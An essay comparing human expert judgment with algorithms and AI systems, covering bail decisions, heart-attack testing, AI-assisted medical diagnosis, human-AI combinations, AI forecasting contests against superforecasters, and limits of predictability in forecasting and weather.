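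This test is clever but partial. The lenient judge has already jailed 10 people, possibly for reasons missing from the algorithm's data, so her private knowledge about them improves the algorithm's results. The comparison also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at telling who is dangerous.

Kleinberg and colleagues ran a policy simulation to estimate what the algorithm could achieve across the city, which also required estimating what the people judges jailed would have done if released. In the simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. A city could have either gain or a mixture of the two, but not both in full.

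Judges might have been pursuing goals the algorithm left out, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. New York's judges presumably knew things that the files omitted, but on average that knowledge did not make up for their errors.

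### Judges who override an algorithm

A few judges may use their private knowledge well even if the average judge does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm alone would have achieved at the same release rate, which separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people should have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that release rate. Any difference should reflect how well she predicts who will miss court or commit a new crime. Because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers estimated their risk from how misconduct rates varied among judges who release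 different shares of similar defendants.

Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the average rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done no worse by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records, so the difference in their accuracy had to come from facts outside the records. Angelova and colleagues tested this with a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts, much like the formulas Goldberg fitted to his psychologists. The skilled judges were more accurate than the algorithm that imitated them, and the unskilled judges were less accurate. In the lens model, the skilled judges'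 advantage would appear as a positive C, the term for useful knowledge outside the formula.

The unskilled judges made mistakes partly because they gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey, they gave far more importance than the skilled judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

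The skilled judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience, so recruiting more of them would be difficult. The one notable difference was that far fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement. A court can't tell which of its judges to trust until it has measured their overrides.

Other studies of overrides have mostly found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, and another in which most of the doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. At a child-abuse hotline, however, a technical fault made a risk tool display some wrong scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. People may be better at noticing when a tool malfunctions than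 at improving on one that works.

### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Test results exist only for the patients they chose to test, so outcomes are selectively missing here too. If an algorithm rates an untested patient as high-risk, the doctor may have overlooked the danger or may have seen a good reason to rule it out.

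Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, separated these explanations by tracking what later happened to the patients. Hospitals record whether patients later have a heart attack or die, even if they were never tested. The researchers found that many untested patients whom the algorithm had rated as high-risk went on to have serious heart problems, so their doctors had often been wrong not to test them. Doctors also tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from the test.

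Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether testing would have helped the untested patients. Doctors on some emergency shifts test more patients than doctors on others, for reasons that have little to do with who arrives, so the researchers compared patients across shifts. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during a shift with more testing, but more testing did not noticeably help patients in general.

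Financial incentives can't easily explain why the same doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. This is a problem for the defence of experts, because Kahneman and Klein counted medicine among the fairly regular environments. But doctors may not get the feedback they need to learn from experience. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the patient later had a heart attack.

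### Doctors, AI systems and doctors using AI

Unlike the heart-attack algorithm, which performs a single task, language models can attempt almost any diagnosis. Researchers have compared them with doctors working alone or with a model's help. The table below gives several of the main results, with scores for the quality of reasoning in the first two rows and rates of correct diagnosis in the rest.

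| Test | AI alone | Doctors using AI | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on written cases, GPT-4 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Decisions about treatment and care, GPT-4 | 44% | 43% | 36% |
| Diagnosis with a system built for collaboration | about the same as doctors using it | 82% or 85% | 75% |
| Early diagnosis of emergency patients, o1 | 67% | – | 50–55% |
| Complex real cases, o3 | 60% | – | 16% |

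*AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* describes the randomised trial from late 2023 that produced the first row. Doctors who could consult a model gained only 2 points, although the model scored 92 percent by itself. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85 percent of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent with ordinary resources. So how doctors and the AI work together can matter, though the doctors still did no better than the AI alone.

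In the emergency study, which used real cases, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67 percent of them (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, 2026). In the last row, 20 internists saw 302 of the model's 377 cases (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care*, 2026).

Microsoft tested a system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. It was right in 83 percent of complex simulated cases, according to *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians. Medical Economics reports that it was about four times as accurate as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but those doctors worked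 without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In practice, a generalist would look such cases up or refer them to a specialist, so the fourfold figure overstates the system's lead over normal medical care.

Specialists have done better against AI. LaGrego's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a 2026 study in which the AI beat less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since dermatologists often learn from a biopsy within days whether they were right. In rheumatology, RheumNow describes a randomised trial of a language model that European regulators had cleared for diagnosis. The model saved doctors time on each case but did not make them more accurate.

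Most of these tests remove the expert's main advantage. The doctor and the AI get the same written case, prepared by someone who has already examined the patient and decided what to record. The tests therefore compare how well each combines a fixed set of facts, as the older studies of formulas did. They don't measure what an expert notices in person, such as when a nurse can tell by looking at a baby that something is wrong.

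Some tests have also covered the gathering of facts. Medical Economics describes one in which Google's AMIE system and physicians each took part in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians who reviewed the consultations rated the AI favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the physicians being tested. In a 2023 trial with real diabetic patients, those who had a voice-based AI adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Part of that difference may come from how often each group's dose was reviewed. These results suggest that AI can gather some of the information that experts have claimed only they can gather, at least when a patient can put it into words.

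### When a person and a machine together beat both

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will probably make the results worse. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI, as Medical Economics notes, but the article's main evidence comes from independent researchers.

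*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever of the two was better alone. Differences are measured in g, roughly the gap in average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

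Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. They point to a set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how accurate someone would be if they always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, assuming the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

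| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

People identifying birds gained most of the accuracy available to them. People judging hotel reviews could also have gained a lot, but their choices left them 4 points below the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference across the 106 experiments. In more than 95 percent of the combinations studied, the person made the final decision, so the results are limited evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Results also varied greatly around the average, and the AI systems tested are now old.

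The mathematics of averaging explains why a less accurate person can either help or harm. Suppose the AI's estimates of some quantity have a typical error of a and the person's have a typical error of h, neither has a bias, and their errors correlate ρ. The combination with the lowest error gives the person's estimate a weight of

(a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah)

This is positive only if ρ is less than a/h. The table shows what happens when the AI's typical error is 10 and the person's is 20.

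| Correlation of errors | Error of a simple average | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| −0.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, giving the person's opinion a weight of one fifth is useful, but giving it equal weight makes the result worse than the AI alone. If the errors are negatively correlated, even a simple average beats the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people who don't know how good the AI's information is. If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with theirs, some strategies guarantee an improvement.

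People's contribution shrinks as AI improves. Suppose the AI's typical error falls from 10 to 5 while the person's stays at 20. If their errors are unrelated, adding the person's judgment can then reduce the AI's error by at most 3 percent, down from 11 percent. For that judgment to deserve any weight, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.25, rather than 0.5.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an ideal decision-maker can never do worse by seeing an AI's advice. So when real people do worse with AI than they would alone, they must be misusing the advice, for example by treating it as independent evidence when it rests on facts they already knew.

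When a person and a machine choose between set answers, a sensible rule for combining their choices keeps any answer they share, as rules in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) do. Any gain must then come from cases where the two disagree. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured the possible gain. The AI alone was right on 68.9 percent of items, and people were right on another 8.9 percent where it was wrong, so always knowing whom to believe would have given 77.8 percent. Their basic method, which relied on confidence to decide when to use people's answers, reached 69.3 percent, capturing less than a twentieth of the possible gain. It failed largely because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

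Other ways of combining human and machine judgment have worked better. In *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models made different errors. Lam and others found that input from physicians improved AI diagnoses of complex cases, according to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. Emanuel and his co-authors may still be right about a doctor who has the final word, but when separate opinions are pooled, no single doctor has to decide when to overrule the machine.

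### Whether the knowledge outweighs the noise

Experts such as the neonatal nurses and the best bail judges clearly have useful private knowledge. The dispute is whether experts can tell this knowledge apart from impressions that feel just as convincing. In the bail and heart-attack studies, most experts could not do this well enough to beat an algorithm that lacked their private knowledge.

Private knowledge can therefore count against experts as well as for them. If a judge sees the defendant as well as the file and still predicts less accurately than the algorithm, she falls further below attainable accuracy than she does below the algorithm, because useful extra facts raise the accuracy she could attain. The skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study give some idea of how much further, because they did better than the algorithm with the same kinds of cases in the same courtrooms.

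This argument is much stronger in fields where most practitioners learn from quick, clear feedback, as dermatologists and fire commanders often do. It would be stronger still if researchers scored these experts on all their predictions, including false alarms, and compared them with an AI given the same view of the patient or the fire.

Some private knowledge can also become public. Researchers wrote down the signs of infection that the nurses recognised, confirmed them at a second hospital, and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. A hospital could put these signs into a formula, which would weigh them the same way for every baby. Nurses would still have to notice the signs, and only they could react to signs that nobody had yet listed.

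## Whether AI systems have overtaken the best human forecasters

At the end of 2026, AI systems and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate at predicting world events. Forecasting allows a fairer comparison between people and machines than diagnosis does, because both work from largely the same public news, whereas a doctor can also examine the patient. If AI accuracy levelled off for good at that of the best people, this would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view that they are already close to the limit of what is attainable, while a clear AI lead over the best human teams would refute it.

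### How an AI forecaster works

Most leading systems use a program to guide general-purpose language models through the research. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one, from the company Cassi AI, that splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts from this material, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

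The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting systems, which it calls bots. According to its maker, the bot that won in spring 2026 runs several news and search services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and pools the forecasts from repeated runs.

Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, each with one model, a news summary and a fixed prompt. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. These bots used to do well, and one won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, which suggests that additional research and pooling now give specialised systems a real advantage. Alexander (2026),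 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that specialised systems are ahead of ordinary models by about six months of progress.

AI systems' main advantage may be the amount of work they can do. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an agent from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He used to think subjective judgment mattered more, but now suspects people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. If he is right, forecasting rewards fast computation more than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

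### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, "market questions", come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events with no record of past frequencies.

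The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It then converts them to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50 percent scores 50:

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores in the table below. The last column shows them converted back to approximate Brier scores.

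| Forecaster | Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |

In July 2026 the Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had now become the first identified system to rank above them on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce an overall gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. Those two results are weaker evidence of parity, since a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce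 them.

Parity came earlier than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey from February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Some of the superforecasters said that an early win would not mean much, because the benchmark's design favoured AI.

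### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the result, responded to the parity report within days. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the benchmark compares steadily improving AI systems with human performance measured in 2024. The Institute had already acknowledged that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time.

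The human snapshot is also small, as only 57 of its market questions have resolved. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that Cassi's system leads the superforecasters on market questions by about 0.005 in adjusted Brier score. Combining the uncertainty Dominus gives for each side produces a margin of error of about 0.024, about five times the lead.

Another objection is that the superforecasters worked alone and forecast once, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. This could matter a lot, since working in a team cut untrained forecasters' error by 18 percent in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The baseline is the median of 39 forecasts, which already removes much of their noise, but it leaves out whatever people learn from each other's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerned trained teams, and ForecastBench has not tested AI against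 a team that discusses the questions.

Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy to answer from data. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases help a great deal with the first, and climate records with the second. Good Judgment says decision-makers usually ask about new situations with little data. The parity result still holds for questions like those in ForecastBench, but this difference limits how far it applies beyond them.

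The most damaging objection, if correct, is that AI systems copy the market. Forecasters see a recent price with each market question, and the Institute itself had found that one model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to the system's own explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

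Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they put the probability of a cut at 100 percent and the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the advantage was tiny, since a forecast of 92 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, against a perfect score of 0. Evidence also accumulates slowly, because there are only about eight such decisions a year.

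### Whether anyone beats the market price

In August 2026 Dominus checked the copying objection against more than 400,000 resolved forecasts. ForecastBench scores a market question by comparing the forecaster's squared error with the market's:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's best entry has an adjusted score of −0.0220.

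Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few entries out of so many will look good by luck. Without that correction, Cassi's entry and the superforecasters both did significantly better. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two separately because others had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its standard in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's entry, which drew attention because it had done well on the same leaderboard.

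The test is also harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. The score compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, not with the price forecasters were shown, as Dominus describes it. The price in the question was ten days older. On average, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767 (lower is better), so someone who copied the price shown would lose to the market by about 0.008 and might count among the 442. On the published index for market questions, copying the older price would score 70.9, and 69 of 273 entries scored higher. This count is not adjusted for luck.

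Ordinary models depend on the price. When the Institute ran its baseline models on the same questions, their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Without the price, these models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, and with it, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price itself.

Cassi's entry, one of the best systems, scored 76.6, well above the 70.9 available from copying market prices. The superforecasters scored 75.6. They had seen market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right. Copying therefore can't explain why Cassi's system matched them. Much of the system's accuracy may still come from the people whose bets set the prices, since the system and the superforecasters both started from those prices and improved on them by a similar amount.

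The Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for entrants on the main leaderboard because they can use tools. It had already disclosed how much the price helps, and it publishes a version of the leaderboard that excludes models given the price.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) is more recent evidence that superforecasters can beat a market. On the day before the election, the superforecasters' average Brier score across 16 races was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket's prices. Both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. About four fifths of the lead came from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won. A single correct judgment about the national mood could explain that. Good Judgment did not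 report how any AI system did.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving both sides the same new questions. In each season of its contest, now called FutureEval, a team of ten professional forecasters with strong records answers some of the questions in the bot tournament. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bot team by performance on other questions, so it doesn't choose bots that were just lucky on the shared ones. In spring 2026 there were 99 shared questions, on subjects such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

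Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the teams' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70 percent chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 69.8 percent.

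The table's averages come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its ranges come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, except the last range, which is an estimate based on Wilson's significance test.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
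| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Metaculus also held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but its series has no score against the professionals for that season.

The early seasons aren't fully comparable. In late 2024 the bot "team" was a single bot. Wilson and Bash report that in early 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions to the contest, which previously had only yes-or-no questions. That may explain part of the drop in 2025, because in the second quarter the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. The improvement by spring 2026 is too large to be explained by the mix of questions, since the bots improved on all three types.

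In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the professionals' "large margin" over the bots as support. The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, removed that support.

In spring, the professionals still outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions. A split this uneven would arise about once in a hundred times if each team were equally likely to win a question. The bots made up for this by winning some questions by large margins. Winning more often doesn't prove greater skill, because exaggerated forecasts can also win more often.

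Individual professionals also did better than individual bots. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The bots caught up as a team because pooling their forecasts improved their scores a lot. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in the same analysis. Adding weak bots made the pool worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

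The two teams' forecasts have also become more alike. Judging from the ranges in the table and the number of questions, the typical difference in score on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. This could be because both teams are approaching the best attainable forecast, or because they are reading the same articles and checking the same betting markets.

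### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, including bots. Each season has about fifty questions on topics such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, two people took the top places and Preseen's bot came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, as Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten. AI systems took the top two places in that Cup in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) calls this the first win for an AI.

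With about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on who comes first. Only two of the top ten people from spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer season. Several bots enter each Cup, which makes it more likely that one of them will be lucky. De Neufville, whose own company competes, compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has equalled the best human forecasters.

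Rankings in the Cup also partly reward taking part, and bots have an advantage in any contest of this kind because they don't get bored. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of its simple bots finished 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025. The bot was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered that many, while most of those it beat had not.

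Large trading profits may have a similar explanation. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. Alexander points out that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person would need several hours for each market. The AI could therefore make large profits without being more accurate than a superforecaster on any one question.

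### Why a tie doesn't show where the ceiling is

The contests show that AI systems can now match elite forecasters on public questions that mostly resolve within months, at far lower cost. They don't show whether AI systems will level off at this accuracy or go on to overtake the forecasters.

The bots' Metaculus scores show slight signs of a plateau. The bots gained almost 19 points in the roughly nine months between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace they would have scored about +7 in summer, but they scored −0.26. However, the summer score has a margin of error of about 6 points and the earlier gain is uncertain by about 9, so steady progress could also have produced these results. It will take several more seasons of scores to tell whether progress has slowed.

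Even a substantial AI lead over superforecasters would be hard to detect on ForecastBench. By Satopää and colleagues' estimates, an AI with none of superforecasters' remaining noise and bias would have a Brier score about a fifth lower than theirs. On the benchmark's market questions, that would be an improvement of about 0.017. But the superforecasters' own score is uncertain by about that much, so the difference might not be statistically significant, however many questions the AI answered.

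A tie can even be evidence that both sides fall short of the best attainable accuracy. Suppose two teams have the same average score but often disagree. If one gives the actual outcome 60 percent and the other 80, their average forecast of 70 scores higher than the average of their two scores. Over many questions, the averaged forecast would therefore beat both teams. With disagreements like those of spring 2026, though, the gain would be no more than about half a point, so this proves that better forecasts are possible but not that they would be much better.

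People and AI systems also share some errors, which comparing their forecasts cannot reveal. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Systems that start from human market prices might repeat these errors and stop improving near human accuracy, even if much better forecasts were possible.

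De Neufville thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because they still have obvious faults: they can't read some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. If they already match the best people despite these faults, fixing the faults should make them more accurate still. This room for improvement is a better reason than the tie itself to expect AI to clearly overtake the best human forecasters, although nobody has measured how much the faults reduce accuracy.

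Parity may not extend to conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. Conditional questions matter more for decisions, because someone choosing between policies needs to know what would follow from each.

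The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. Harford reported in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to repeat the old flaw. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts on questions asked by real decision-makers.

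## How much error could still be removed, and what removing it would be worth

A tie between AI systems and the best human forecasters does not show how much more accurate either could become. That depends on the highest attainable accuracy, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate it from the best scores so far, agreement between different methods, large datasets and, in a few fields, theory.

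### Estimating a ceiling from data

The best score so far is only a lower bound on attainable accuracy. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* points out that, for economic models, nobody can work out the best achievable fit from the fit of an existing model.

When very different methods agree, as in Goel and colleagues' football study, that is some evidence that little error is left to remove. But methods can also agree because they lack the same facts or make the same mistake. The formulas that failed to beat Goldberg's rule had missed a pattern that Ganzach later found.

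The economist Drew Fudenberg and his colleagues use a more direct method. Their measure, completeness, is the error a model removes as a share of the error that any model could remove:

completeness = (naive rule's error − model's error) / (naive rule's error − lowest attainable error)

The naive rule might predict the average outcome every time. *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines the lowest attainable error as the error of the best possible rule for predicting the outcome from the listed facts, however complicated that rule is.

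Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that lowest error with a lookup table. They group cases that share exactly the same facts and predict each group's average outcome. If every group is large, no predictor with only those facts can do noticeably better. With n past cases per group, the table's expected squared error is higher than the irreducible error by a fraction 1/n, so 100 cases per group give an estimate about 1 percent too high. Getting 100 cases per group would take about 13,000 cases for seven yes-or-no facts, which make 128 groups, and more than 100 million for twenty, which make over a million groups.

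The method has found little room for improvement in some models and a lot in others. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that existing models are nearly as accurate as possible at predicting how much a simple lottery is worth to people, and how often players cooperate on average in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray). In other settings, economists' models are far less accurate than machine learning.

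Geopolitical forecasting has no such dataset, because no two wars or elections share all the relevant facts. The formula still shows how much the share of possible improvement already achieved depends on the lowest attainable score, which is unknown. In the intelligence community's tournament, superforecasters scored 0.08, against about 0.15 for a constant forecast of 19 percent. Without their remaining noise and bias, they would have scored about 0.064. If that was the lowest attainable score, they had already achieved about 80 percent of the possible improvement. If better use of public information could have lowered the score to 0.04, they had achieved only 64 percent.

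### Weather, where theory sets a limit

Meteorologists have a theory of why their forecasts must eventually fail. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, the number of days for which a forecast stays useful is

d × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately therefore adds about 3.3 × d days, however good the measurements were before. Heninger and Johnson call this pattern "logarithmic returns".

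The butterfly effect, in its strict sense, further reduces the returns from better measurement. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that errors in small features of a turbulent flow can double faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, halving each time, the total gain would never exceed ten days.

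In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated this limit in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* by comparing runs of the same model. They ran the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ten times from each of six dates, with starting errors a tenth of the present size, so only those errors could make the runs diverge. By day 15, the runs from Christmas Eve 2015 looked like weather picked at random for the season. One had northern Europe slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold, whereas in reality northern Europe had a severe cold spell and most of the United States was near normal.

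Zhang and colleagues concluded that near-perfect measurements would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to 5 days, from about 10 to about 15. Extending them from 7 days to about 10 had taken thirty years. For Atlantic hurricanes, the average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was smaller in 2016 than the error two days ahead had been in 1990. Zhang and colleagues think this improvement may have saved billions of dollars.

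The two-week figure is not firmly established. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study that extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. In some later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods behind the 2019 estimate, prompting a published *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

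Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, for forecasts from days to two weeks ahead, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather. An earlier estimate had put the requirement at 10³⁰ years, but it assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that closely matched today. Researchers had taken the limit of that one method as a reason to doubt all forecasting from data.

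The AI models also lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that very small errors grew too slowly at first. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this helps to explain why the models are so accurate. The training data leave out small, fast features of the weather, so a model learns their average effect on larger systems without the rapid error growth they cause. One version of the AI system Pangu-Weather steps forward 24 hours at a time and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Another steps forward 1 hour at a time and had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

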